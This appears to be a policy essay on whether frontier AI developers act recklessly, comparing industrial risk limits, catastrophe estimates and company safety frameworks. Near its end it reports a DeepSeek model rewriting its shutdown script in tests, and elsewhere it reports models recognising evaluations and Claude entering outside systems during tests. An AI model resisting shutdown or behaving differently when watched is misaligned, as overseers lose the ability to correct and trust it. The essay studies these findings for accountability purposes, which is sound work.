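Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai (also called Zhipu), has been about as open as the Americans about recursive self-improvement. In September 2026 he wrote that one of the company's models had spent two weeks improving the software that runs it and roughly tripled the system's throughput. He wrote that the company was still far from full self-improvement, but that the smallest loop already existed. People still set the goals and reviewed every high-risk change. Z.ai had just raised new money and set aside 60% of it for this work, according to 凤凰网's *唐杰发文：智谱实现了RSI的最小循环* (2026).

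Tang has argued that self-improving AI will create new risks for human oversight (Li, 2026, *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI*), and Thorbecke quotes him calling for international cooperation to keep it safe. The decision to review high-risk changes is also evidence that the company knew of the risk, because a company that saw none would have no reason to label some changes "high-risk". Tang disagrees with many Americans mainly about the remedy. In July he argued that AI security comes from openness, not barriers (Popa, 2026, *Zhipu's founder makes the case for open frontier AI*).

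Other Chinese companies have shown by their actions that they knew of the risk. Thorbecke reports that Moonshot reduced the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro and that DeepSeek commissioned an outside assessment of whether its V4 Pro system could escape human control. A company that had never considered the danger would have no reason to take either step.

These companies can also be expected to know what independent researchers have found. Thorbecke reports in a newspaper column that a Shanghai safety laboratory with ties to Fudan University tested five leading open-weight models and found that the basic building blocks of loss of control were already appearing and could be measured. Thorbecke names neither the laboratory nor the models and gives no scores, so the finding can't be linked to any one developer. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026),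 a published report from Shanghai AI Laboratory, assessed models for related dangers, including cyberattack, manipulation and strategic deception.

Outsiders can study an open-weight model without the developer's help, so the developer may not know what they have found. But after a laboratory publishes results on a named model, the model's developer would have to ignore them to remain unaware of the findings.

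The Chinese government has also acknowledged the danger in writing. Its AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, released in September 2026, added loss of control to its list of risks. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that in November *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that an intelligence explosion could produce AI whose goals conflict with people's expectations and threaten human survival. Thorbecke notes that officials also publicly dismiss existential threats as American fearmongering. Even so, no Chinese developer could now claim that the risk had never been raised.

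### Europe, and a developer that sincerely denies the danger

Mistral's leaders have played down severe risk. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, told *The New York Times* in 2024 that he didn't believe in artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most tasks), and likened talk of it to talk of creating God. If he, or anyone in his position, is sincere, could the company still be reckless?

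Under a subjective standard, such as the Model Penal Code's or England's, people who honestly believe there is no risk are at most negligent, however foolish the belief. They can still be reckless under an objective standard if someone else in their place would have seen the risk. The Restatement (Third) combines the two standards.

How obvious the danger is depends on the harm. After OpenAI's "Critical" rating, a developer whose model has similar hacking skills would find it very hard to argue that the danger was not apparent. Loss of control is more open to dispute. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviewed systems available up to mid-2025 and judged loss of control "weakly plausible", largely because the evidence came from artificial experiments whose results may not carry over to ordinary use. An executive who studied that evidence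 and was unconvinced did not overlook an obvious risk.

That defence covers fewer cases than it seems to. The review states that its rating describes weak evidence, not a low risk. An executive who says "nobody has proved it" is admitting that a disaster might happen, and is therefore aware of a risk. Only someone who has really ruled the danger out can rely on sincere denial. The review also notes that the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI lists loss of control among four risks that developers must assess. Mistral signed that code, so it has at least agreed to assess the risk.

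A developer can disbelieve in one danger and still know of others. Mensch's remark was about a kind of AI that he thought would not arrive, and it has no bearing on whether an existing model could help a criminal break into a hospital. Critics can also compare a developer's denial with its conduct. If a company publicly calls severe risk a fantasy while its engineers test for it and its lawyers draft terms to limit liability for it, the denial is probably not sincere.

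### A developer that never runs the test

If the company with the software agent had never run its 1,000 trials, the executive would have received no report and might seem not to have known of the risk.

Under a subjective standard, whether a company was reckless to skip tests depends on why it skipped them. If it never occurred to anyone that an agent with network access might misuse it, the company was at most negligent. If an executive suspected that it might, the executive was already aware of a risk and could be reckless, even without test results showing how large the danger was.

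Wilful blindness matters most for offences that require actual knowledge. In 2011 the US Supreme Court held that defendants are wilfully blind only if they believe a fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. In one of Perrier's examples, a data scientist notices signs of a serious side effect during a drug trial and asks to run a simple check, but a manager who fears losing approval for the drug tells her to stick to the plan. A manager at an AI company who postponed a hacking test until after launch, for fear of what it would show, would be doing much the same.

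The objective standard is harder on developers that don't test their models, particularly those behind the frontier. A developer some months behind can usually read about a dangerous ability in another developer's system card before its own models acquire it, so it has the facts that make the danger obvious even if it never tests for it.

Running a test is not enough if the developer has reason to distrust the result. Models increasingly notice when they are being tested. Apollo Research found that GPT-6 Astra voiced a suspicion that it was in a test in 41.1% of samples, up from 27.7% for the previous generation, 凤凰网 reported. In an evaluation of a DeepSeek model, the rate was 77% to 95% in tests with an obvious safety conflict, and 25% to 67% when the testers disguised the task as ordinary engineering or research. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use.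 Developers who know this and still rely on one obvious test are knowingly using a weak check, which Perrier classes as reckless.

### Whether this element punishes candour

If a company publishes its test results and warns the public, critics can easily prove that it knew its model was dangerous. They may be unable to prove this of a company that has an equally dangerous model but publishes nothing. If a finding of recklessness depended on such proof, lawyers would advise companies to write less down. That would make the industry more secretive and probably more dangerous, and the standard would be hardest on companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which have said the most about the risks.

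American courts generally don't let injured people use repairs made after an accident to prove negligence, partly because companies might otherwise leave hazards unrepaired. The rule doesn't cover warnings a company gave before the accident, so it does little to protect an AI developer that has spoken openly about risks.

One reply is to impose a duty to test. If every developer must check for the main severe risks before deploying a powerful model, then having no test results is itself a failing and protects a company much less. Perrier similarly treats deploying a high-stakes system without any validation as evidence of a gross departure from professional norms. Strictly, that is evidence of poor precautions rather than awareness, so a company that never tested might be cleared on the first element but not on the third. The duty would also have to specify which tests to run and how realistic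 they must be, or companies would choose the easiest.

Another approach is to count disclosure as a precaution. If a hospital learns that a new model can find flaws in its software, it can repair them sooner, and a government can prepare. On this view, OpenAI's "Critical" rating counts against it on the first element and for it on the third. So does Amodei's promise, described in *Who Can Say No?*, to give outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access to Anthropic, if the company keeps it. The credit should depend on what other people can do with the information. A vague warning that AI may end the world doesn't help anyone defend a hospital, and may even advertise the product as powerful.

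These replies weaken the objection but don't fully answer it, because critics will always have more to quote from a company that talks openly. Critics can correct for this by asking silent companies for the results that candid ones have published, and by reporting any refusals. Courts sometimes let jurors assume that records a party deliberately destroyed would have hurt its case. A refusal to publish is weaker evidence, since companies also have commercial and security reasons to keep results private. But when a rival has found a dangerous ability in a comparable model, the silent company should have to explain why its own model would be different.

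## How large a risk is too large

The second element of recklessness is the size of the risk. Almost everything people do carries some risk, so being aware of a risk isn't enough to make someone reckless. Criminal codes give no figure for how large the risk must be, but regulators of power stations, aircraft and chemical plants have had to choose figures, and they have published their reasons.

### Limits in other industries

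Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) sorts risks into three bands. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* treats a risk as unacceptable if it gives a member of the public who has not chosen it more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of death a year. For workers the figure is 1 in 1,000. HSE regards anything below 1 in a million a year as broadly acceptable. In the band between, operators must keep adding precautions until the next one would cost grossly more than the harm it prevents. This is stricter than comparing the burden of a precaution (B) with the probability of the harm times the size of the loss (P × L). A company that stays under the upper limit can therefore still be at fault for leaving out a cheap precaution.

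HSE has a separate limit for disasters. The chance of an accident that kills 50 or more people at a major industrial site should be no more than 1 in 5,000 per year. The figure comes from the industrial plants at Canvey Island on the Thames. Parliament discussed reports on the danger to residents, and after improvements ministers judged the remaining risk just tolerable. HSE turned that judgment into a general guideline.

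Britain's nuclear regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), is stricter. Under its *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities*, the yearly chance of an accident at any site that causes 100 or more deaths, immediately or eventually, should be at most 1 in 100,000, and ideally 1 in 10 million. The approach goes back to a 1990 report on a proposed power station at Hinkley Point.

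In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) decided that a nuclear plant should add no more than 0.1% to its neighbours' existing average risk of dying in an accident, and no more than 0.1% to their existing risk of dying of cancer. According to the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, people living nearby would have no special cause for concern at that level. The commission also proposed that a large release of radioactive material should happen less than once in a million years of reactor operation. These goals guide regulators, and a plant does not break the law by missing them.

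Aviation's best-known risk figure, 1 in a billion per flight hour, came from a chain of rough estimates. In the 1960s, British officials certifying Concorde put the rate of severe accidents at about 1 per million flight hours and guessed that failures in the aircraft's systems caused a tenth of them. That gave a target of 1 in 10 million per hour for all such failures. The officials then assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 kinds of catastrophic failure and allowed each a hundredth of the total, which is 1 in a billion. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) still uses the figure. But the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) warns that the figure is not a goal for the accident rate, and that a calculation isn't enough if experience suggests the failure can happen.

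The Dutch limits for hazardous sites are the strictest. *Acceptance criteria in Denmark and the EU*, a 2009 review by the Danish Environmental Protection Agency, gives them as 1 in 100,000 a year for accidents with more than 10 deaths, 1 in 10 million for more than 100, and 1 in a billion for more than 1,000. The permitted chance falls a hundredfold each time the death toll rises tenfold, so the Dutch rule treats one large disaster as much worse than many small accidents that together kill the same number of people.

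### What the limits would allow for a million deaths

No regulator wrote these rules with a million deaths in mind, so applying them to AI means extending them well beyond their intended range. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which HSE has since withdrawn, shows one way to do this for chemical sites. It assumes that if an accident would kill ten times as many people, its permitted chance should be ten times smaller. Starting from HSE's limit for 50 deaths, the permitted chance of a million deaths is

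(1 / 5,000) × (50 / 1,000,000) = 1 / 100,000,000 a year.

The table applies the same assumption to ONR's upper limit and to aviation, and it applies the Dutch hundredfold rule to the Dutch limits. The aviation figure is for an airliner that carries 200 people and flies 3,000 hours a year, with a 1 in 10 million chance per hour of a catastrophic systems failure. The NRC's guideline doesn't vary with the number of deaths, so its figure stays the same.

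| Regulator | Starting point | Permitted chance of a million deaths, per year |
|---|---|---|
| NRC | Large release: 1 in 1 million per reactor | 1 in 1 million |
| FAA | Systems failure: 1 in 10 million per flight hour | About 1 in 17 million |
| HSE | 50 or more deaths: 1 in 5,000 per site | 1 in 100 million |
| ONR | 100 or more deaths: 1 in 100,000 per site | 1 in 1 billion |
| Netherlands | More than 1,000 deaths: 1 in 1 billion per site | 1 in 1 quadrillion |

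The Dutch figure is useless in practice because no engineer could show that anything was that safe. The other figures differ by a factor of 1,000, so they can't settle a close case. But they show that regulators who accept a small chance of killing 50 people would accept only a minute chance of killing a million.

Limits on individual risk apply directly to human extinction, because if an event would kill everyone, each person's chance of dying in it equals the chance that it happens. HSE's limit for the public would allow at most a 1 in 10,000 chance a year. The NRC's 0.1% rule would allow about 1 in 2 million, since Americans had roughly a 1 in 2,000 chance a year of dying in an accident when the commission adopted it. HSE's figure is the highest that any of these rules could support for a risk people have not chosen.

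### Estimates of an AI catastrophe

Several people who build AI have given far higher figures. In September 2025 an interviewer at an Axios event asked Dario Amodei of Anthropic for his "p(doom)", slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe. He answered 25%. In March 2024 Elon Musk put the chance that AI would end humanity at 10% or 20%. Neither gave a time period, but Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10%, mentioned earlier, was for a decade.

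Surveys give lower figures. In late 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. It asked some of them for the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" within the next 100 years. The median answer was 5%. In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked specialists and "superforecasters", people with strong records of predicting world events, to estimate the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, counting a fall in the population to below 5,000 as extinction.

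The last column of the table spreads each estimate evenly over its period, so that it can be compared with the industrial limits.

| Source | Event | Estimate | Rough chance per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, 2025 | Things go "really, really badly" | 25% | No period given |
| Musk, 2024 | AI ends humanity | 10% or 20% | No period given |
| Hubinger, 2026 | AI kills everyone within a decade | Above 10% | More than 1 in 100 |
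| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or severe disempowerment within 100 years | 5% (median) | 1 in 2,000 |
| AI specialists, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 3% (median) | 1 in 2,600 |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% (median) | 1 in 20,000 |

Hubinger's estimate is more than 100 times HSE's limit for the public. The researchers' median is five times that limit, although their question also covered outcomes in which people survive but lose control of their future. The superforecasters' estimate is half of HSE's limit but would still be 100 times the NRC's.

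Estimates of the risk of an AI catastrophe are opinions. Aviation investigators can calculate crash rates from past flights, and nuclear engineers can estimate the odds of accidents that have rarely or never happened from the failure rates of parts such as pumps and valves. AI developers have neither kind of record. Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) acknowledges that their numbers, where they have any, often come from consulting experts. The forum is an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

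The AI Impacts survey suggests that people hold these opinions loosely. It asked another group of researchers about extinction or disempowerment caused specifically by a failure to control AI. That is only one way AI could cause such an outcome, so it can't be more likely than all of them together. Yet the median answer was 10%, twice the median for the broader question. Both surveys also predate today's models.

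A chief executive who sincerely puts the chance of disaster at 25% cannot also defend the company by calling the risk negligible, even though the estimate is only an opinion. But every estimate in the table covers the risk from all AI, whoever develops or uses it, so none shows how much of that risk comes from a single company or model.

### Why developers set limits on ability

A risk threshold is a stated limit on how likely and how severe a harm may be, such as HSE's 1 in 5,000. Most AI developers instead use capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, found them in nine of the twelve company policies it examined. One of Anthropic's thresholds at the time was the ability to significantly help people with only a basic scientific education obtain or use weapons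 of mass destruction.

Developers have a good reason for this choice, which is that they can test what a model can do. To estimate the risk, they would also have to know how people will use it. Suppose 20 people a year try to use a model to make a pathogen, 5% of them get past its safeguards, and each of those has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster. The expected number of disasters is

20 × 0.05 × 0.001 = 0.001 a year,

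or one every 1,000 years. If each of the three inputs could be ten times too high or too low, the true figure could be anywhere from one disaster every year to one every million years. A company could defend almost any release by choosing convenient inputs. Microsoft, in a policy that METR quotes, explained that it preferred qualitative thresholds because methods of assessing AI risk were still developing.

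A capability threshold only determines when a developer should add safeguards. Someone still has to judge whether those safeguards reduce the risk enough. Frontier Model Forum describes how its members made that judgment in 2025, in terms that give an outsider nothing to check: OpenAI asked whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and Amazon whether they "appropriately mitigate" it.

Collman, Rogero and Brewer reviewed five companies' safety frameworks in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* and found that none stated how much risk the company would accept after taking precautions. All three work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which expects superintelligence to end in disaster. They suspect that companies omit the numbers because honest ones would look reckless. That is plausible but hard to prove, and companies may also omit the numbers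 because they are difficult to calculate. Either way, the three reasonably demand that each developer publish its best estimate of the risk, with the range of uncertainty, and update it as evidence arrives.

Risk thresholds and capability thresholds work best together. A developer, or preferably a government, could first decide what chance of a given disaster is tolerable, then work out which AI abilities would push the risk above that level without safeguards, and test for those abilities. The estimate would be rough, but critics could see which assumption they disagreed with.

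### How ten small risks become a large one

Developers also have to decide what to compare a model with. Its marginal risk is the risk it adds to what other available models and tools already pose. Absolute risk is the total risk, whoever contributes to it.

Suppose a government would tolerate an increase of 1 in 1,000 in the annual chance of a catastrophic cyberattack, compared with 2023. Ten developers each plan to release a model that would add 0.9 in 1,000. If each developer counts only what its own model adds to the risk from those already available, it finds an increase below the limit and goes ahead. Together they add about 9 in 1,000, nine times the limit. The Frontier Model Forum calls this gradual growth "risk creep". If they all measured from 2023 instead, the second developer would find that its release brought the total to 1.8 in 1,000, and would have to stop or add safeguards.

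The risks don't always add up so neatly. Criminals need only one model that will help them, so the tenth model with a given ability may make little difference. Imagine ten equally capable models, each with an independent 5% chance of having a serious hole in its safeguards. The chance that criminals can exploit at least one is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%.

With nine models, the total risk would be 37%. The tenth developer can truthfully say that it added only three percentage points, but so could any other developer if it released last.

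The Frontier Model Forum reports that in 2025 Meta asked whether a model made "net new" harms possible, and that Microsoft and Amazon also compared models with tools already available. Anthropic compared a model's risk before safeguards with a fixed 2023 baseline. OpenAI allowed itself to adjust its safeguards if a rival released a similar system without comparable protections, but only if it could confirm that this would not meaningfully increase overall risk. Promises that depend on rivals in this way are called competitor-contingent commitments.

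A fixed baseline has two drawbacks. If only careful developers use one, they may hold back a model while customers turn to a riskier alternative. It also doesn't account for the world becoming more or less dangerous for reasons unrelated to AI. Marginal risk is therefore useful for predicting what one release will change, but it can't show that the industry as a whole is safe enough.

Older industries avoid this problem by starting with the total and dividing it. The Concorde officials allowed 1 in 10 million for all catastrophic systems failures and gave each of 100 possible failures a share. The NRC's advisers similarly supported limiting any single issue to about a tenth of a safety goal. Nobody has divided a total among AI developers. Until someone does, outsiders can ask whether the combined risk would be tolerable if every developer with a similar model made the same choice. They should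 ask this of an American company that cites a downloadable Chinese model as its baseline, and of a Chinese company that cites an American one.

### Risks that nobody can measure

Some people reply that a risk nobody can measure can't be called excessive, and they have a point about extinction. People are bad at telling a 1 in 1,000 chance from 1 in 1 million when they have no experience of either, so even the superforecasters' estimate could be thousands of times too high. Comparing that estimate with HSE's limit makes it look more exact than it is.

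But the argument would also excuse dangers that regulators have always taken seriously. When the NRC set its safety goals, it left out sabotage because it had no basis for measuring the risk. It still said it intended to do everything necessary to keep that risk very low. Judge Barbier likewise found BP reckless without calculating the probability of a blowout.

The argument that the risk can't be estimated is weaker for cyberattacks than for extinction. Developers can measure how often a model breaks into test systems, and investigators can count real attacks. A company with this evidence can't justify refusing to estimate the risk of hacking because the risk of extinction is unknown.

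Others argue that deep uncertainty is itself a reason for caution. The arithmetic supports them when high estimates remain plausible. If a developer thinks there is an even chance that a system's yearly risk of disaster is 1 in 1 million or 1 in 100, the average is

½ × 0.000001 + ½ × 0.01 ≈ 0.005,

or 1 in 200. The reassuring possibility hardly lowers the average, because the alarming one dominates it. Regulators take the same view to some extent. The NRC uses average estimates but also requires its staff to understand the uncertainties behind them, and ONR tells inspectors to be pessimistic when a plant only just meets a target.

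This reasoning can be applied too widely, because one can imagine a small chance of catastrophe from almost any new technology, and from delaying one. It is strongest when waiting would produce information. If a month of tests could show which of the two estimates is right, a developer has little excuse for releasing the system before running them. Delay alone achieves less if no foreseeable test could settle the question, and the case for caution then rests on limiting what the system can do.

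### Lives saved

Large benefits can make a larger risk acceptable. HSE gives the example of electricity, which kills people every year but saves many more by powering lights, heating and life-support machines. AI could also save lives by speeding up medical research, in which case delaying it would lead to deaths too.

A simple calculation shows how far this argument goes. Suppose faster progress in AI would save a million lives a year, so that a one-year delay would cost a million lives. About 8 billion people are alive. Counting only deaths among them, the delay would save more lives than it cost if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than

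1,000,000 / 8,000,000,000 = 0.0125 percentage points.

Even if AI could prevent all of the roughly 60 million deaths each year, a one-year delay would break even if it lowered the risk by only 0.75 percentage points. Someone who agrees with Hubinger would therefore need very little evidence that a delay improved safety before supporting it. Someone who agrees with the superforecasters could reasonably oppose a long delay, because the superforecasters put the whole risk at 0.38%. The two sides disagree more about how large the danger is and whether a delay would reduce it than about the value of medicine.

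A benefit can justify a risk only if getting the benefit requires taking that risk. If a company could discover the same drugs with a less capable model, or with the same model under tighter security, those drugs don't justify the more dangerous option. Likewise, a developer that counts only the risk it adds beyond what rivals would create anyway must count benefits the same way, leaving out cures that those rivals would also have found.

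### People who never agreed to the risk

The industrial limits are stricter for people who haven't chosen the risk. HSE's limit for the public is a tenth of its limit for workers, who are paid and can, in principle, leave. Residents of Canvey Island didn't individually choose their risk, but they could vote for the Parliament that discussed it.

People in Kenya or Brazil have no vote in the United States or China, where most frontier developers work. If an AI system started a pandemic or escaped human control, it could kill them along with everyone else. Older rules offer little guidance on risks to people abroad. The UK Office for Nuclear Regulation's target for nuclear accidents counts only deaths in the United Kingdom, although radiation crosses borders. If AI developers or their governments counted harm in the same way, they would leave out most of the people at risk.

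Requiring everyone's consent would be unworkable, because one objector could veto any technology. People abroad also stand to gain from AI, particularly where doctors and teachers are scarce, and most of them never agreed to go without it either. So a lack of consent doesn't make every risk unacceptable. But it is a reason for a stricter limit on risk, as it is in HSE's rules, and for letting people outside the developer's country see the evidence and influence the decision. The Frontier Model Forum itself accepts that companies shouldn't settle the acceptable balance of risk and benefit alone, and calls for inclusive public discussion. A vote in Congress or a decision in Beijing would give a developer one country's permission, but people in every other country would still bear the risk.

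## What careful developers do, and how companies in different countries compare

The third element of recklessness is the precautions a developer takes. Judging them requires a standard of care, the level of precaution that the law or a profession expects of someone doing a given activity. Surgeons and airlines have developed their standards over decades, while AI developers began writing theirs down only in 2023. Companies in several countries have nonetheless accepted the outline of a standard. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies, among them Z.ai in China and Mistral in France, promised to publish safety frameworks. Four more joined later, and by December 2025 twelve of the twenty had published one, according to METR.

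### The main precautions

Seven precautions come up repeatedly in these frameworks and in outside assessments of them.

A careful developer tests whether its model can do specific dangerous things, such as break into a well-defended network. Testers need to bring out the model's full ability, because attackers will try to. For biological weapons, the most direct test is an uplift trial, in which one group of people attempts a safe version of a dangerous task with the model's help and another without it. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), none of the nine companies it covers had run such a trial on the flagship model under review.

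Outsiders should test the model too, since a company that wants to launch has a reason to accept a reassuring result. The value of outside testing depends on how much access the testers get, who pays them and whether they can publish unfavorable results. The institute's reviewers found that almost no company had secured a truly independent review of its safety tests.

Theft of a model's weights would undo most other safeguards, because the thief could run the model without the filters and monitoring on the company's own service. Eleven of the twelve frameworks that METR compared include a commitment to protect the weights. A developer that publishes its weights needs this protection only until release, but it has to finish every other precaution by then.

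A careful company also ties its safeguards to capability thresholds, and sets those thresholds before a launch date puts pressure on the decision. Under OpenAI's framework, a model that reaches the "High" level for a given danger needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development.

Nine of the twelve frameworks state conditions for halting a release, and eight state conditions for halting development. The value of these commitments depends on who can enforce them. OpenAI's leaders can override its Safety Advisory Group, and the institute's reviewers could not tell who at Google DeepMind could stop a release without the executives' agreement. Still, both OpenAI and Anthropic have recently slowed down. According to *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026), OpenAI said in November that it had paused some internal training to meet its safety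 standards. Anthropic postponed the start of training for its next model from November to January to allow more time for safeguards.

When something goes wrong, a prompt report lets other people look for the same fault. For example, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had entered three organisations' systems during tests, which gave other developers a reason to search their own logs. California and the European Union now legally require some incident reporting.

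Employees may notice a danger before anyone else, and they need a safe way to report it if their managers won't listen. Among the nine companies in the index, only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblowing policy. Meta's written policy was reasonable, but the reviewers marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

### Why common practice is not a defence

No developer takes all seven precautions fully. A company that leaves one out can often reply, truthfully, that its competitors do the same.

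An American appeals court rejected a similar reply in 1932. Four years earlier, two tugs, the T.J. Hooper and the Montrose, were towing barges of coal from Virginia to New York when a gale sank two of the barges off New Jersey. Radio forecasts had warned of the storm, and other tug captains who heard them took shelter. Neither tug had a working radio, and most tug companies didn't supply radios.

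Judge Learned Hand, who set out his formula for negligence fifteen years later, agreed with the trial judge that the tugs were unfit for the voyage without radios and that their owner was liable. A reliable radio cost little and would have kept the barges out of the storm. Hand accepted that common practice is usually a good guide to reasonable care. But he wrote that a "whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, and that courts must decide for themselves what care requires. Some tugs already carried radios, and this mattered because it showed that the others could have.

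A comparison of the twelve published frameworks suggests that AI developers are in much the same position. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), working at the nonprofit SaferAI, scored each framework against 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework could score from 0% on a criterion, if it didn't mention the practice, to 100%, if it described the practice fully. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "may consider". Two researchers scored the frameworks, and two others checked the scores for consistency.

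The scores were low everywhere, with a median of 18%. Anthropic got 34% and OpenAI 33%, followed by G42 of the United Arab Emirates (24%), Meta (21%), Google DeepMind (20%), Microsoft and Amazon (both 18%), xAI and NVIDIA (both 16%), the American start-up Magic (11%), Naver of South Korea (10%) and Cohere of Canada (8%).

Low marks against such a demanding list don't prove carelessness, because older industries took decades to develop these practices. What AI companies have shown to be possible is a better guide. Stelling and colleagues found that a framework matching the highest score any company achieved on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

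| Part of the framework | What it covers | Median | Best existing practices combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | Finding known and unknown dangers | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | Setting limits on risk and measuring against them | 17% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | Security, safeguards and monitoring | 21% | 54% |
| Risk governance | Who decides, who checks and what the public learns | 20% | 75% |

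The gap is widest in governance. Only Anthropic described in detail a senior executive responsible for risk, and seven of the twelve companies gave no role to internal auditors. These arrangements need no new science, and the other companies could copy them from banks.

Some companies with poor overall scores also have good practices. Amazon, which had the median score, gave the most detailed account of how it protects weights. Naver promised to test its models every three months, or sooner if their performance increased sixfold. xAI scored 0% for protecting weights but published the clearest description of the steps someone might take to make a biological weapon with AI. A company that leaves out one of these practices will find it hard to argue that the practice is unworkable, just as the tug owner could not argue that radios were unworkable.

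Company frameworks offer less to copy in some areas. None described a process for discovering kinds of danger that the company hadn't already listed. None set a measurable target for safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for people trying to get round them. Within risk treatment, the frameworks scored lowest on assurance that a model would not escape control, with a median of 6%, and several companies listed only research they hoped to do.

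The T.J. Hooper ruling helps less here, because the tugs in that case could have carried working radios, and no AI developer has yet found a safeguard that works for this problem. But a developer that doesn't know how to make a system safe can still limit what the system has access to, or wait before building it. Those options matter more when there is no good safeguard.

### Grades for nine companies

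The Future of Life Institute assesses what companies do as well as what they promise in their frameworks, and it includes companies that have published no framework. Its staff gathered evidence up to June 3, 2026, on 37 indicators in six subjects, using company documents, test results, news reports and a survey that five of the nine companies completed. Seven outside experts graded the subjects they knew best and chose how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades for each subject, then averaged the six subject grades, on a scale from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+).

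The table gives each company's overall result and its grades in the three subjects closest to the list of precautions.

| Company | Country | Overall grade | Score | Risk assessment | Safety framework | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B |
| OpenAI | United States | C | 2.28 | C+ | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | United States | C | 2.01 | C+ | C | C- |
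| Meta | United States | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | China | D- | 0.88 | F | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | D- | 0.87 | F | D- | D- |
| xAI | United States | F | 0.65 | D- | D | F |
| DeepSeek | China | F | 0.47 | F | F | F |
| Mistral | France | F | 0.33 | F | F | F |

The institute concluded that poor safety is a global problem, since one company each from the United States, China and Europe failed. That is reasonable but incomplete, because the four best companies are all American. The five American companies average 1.78 and the three Chinese ones 0.74, a difference of about one grade point, while Anthropic and xAI, both American, differ by about two. Grades therefore vary somewhat by country, but much more by company. The index includes only one European company, which is too few to draw conclusions about Europe.

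The institute appears to round scores down, so another 0.05 points would have raised xAI's grade from failing to a D-.

xAI's position depends heavily on what the index counts. It did better than all three Chinese companies on both risk assessment and its safety framework. It came below Z.ai and Alibaba overall mainly because it failed a subject called current harms, in which reviewers criticised its Grok model for producing sexual images of people, including minors. That is serious misconduct, and it could support a separate charge of recklessness. But someone asking only about precautions against cyberattacks or biological weapons would put xAI fifth, ahead of every Chinese company.

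Even the leading companies scored no higher than D+ on existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, and six of the nine companies failed. The reviewers also criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening earlier promises to pause.

### What Chinese companies publish

Chinese companies' low grades partly reflect how little they disclose. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that SemiAnalysis, a Californian research firm, reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 15, 2026. It could match published safety results to 31 specific models (3.6%). Only nine models (1.1% of the total) had such results by the day of launch. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813 models.

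The count covers only published test results, and companies may have run tests they kept private. It also gives every release equal weight. A company that releases one powerful model with full test results and nine minor models with none would score 10%, even though it disclosed the results that mattered most. A count limited to each company's most capable models would be more useful.

The figure also cannot show that Chinese companies disclose less than others, because SemiAnalysis counted only Chinese releases. A fair comparison would have to apply the same rule to every model from Google, Meta and Mistral, including small and specialised ones. The American record would not be perfect, since xAI launched Grok 4 without a system card.

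The index's risk-assessment grades are better for this purpose because the reviewers looked at the flagship models of companies in all three regions. Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral all received an F, xAI a D-, and the other four American companies between D+ and C+. So the leading American companies disclosed more about their tests than the Chinese companies in the index, and Mistral disclosed no more than the Chinese companies.

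Chinese practice has changed since the institute and SemiAnalysis gathered their evidence. Tencent published an 81-page system card for its Hy4 model that included independent evaluations of severe risks. According to Thorbecke, Tencent was the first major Chinese AI company to do so. Outsiders can now check the tests and compare them with those of other companies, though the card's length doesn't guarantee that it is rigorous.

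DeepSeek paid Concordia AI to assess the August version of its V4 Pro model. According to Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), Concordia designed and ran the tests itself, DeepSeek could not revise or veto the findings, and the two agreed the fee in advance. These terms compare well with American practice. Stelling and colleagues checked twelve company frameworks for a promise not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings, and all twelve scored zero. But DeepSeek's arrangement covered only one assessment, whereas a promise in a framework would apply to every assessment.

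Concordia tested V4 Pro for cyberattack, biological and chemical dangers, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Crónica Viva's *DeepSeek pagó una evaluación externa* (2026) reported that Concordia found the model substantially safer than the version released in April, with only a limited ability to copy itself or deceive its creators. But in some tests the model rewrote the script that was supposed to shut it down. It did so 40% of the time without DeepSeek's filters and 12% of the time with them, according to *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *DeepSeek's V4 Pro Rewrote Its Own Shutdown Script*, noted that the tests were scripted, so we can't tell from them how often this would happen in ordinary use.

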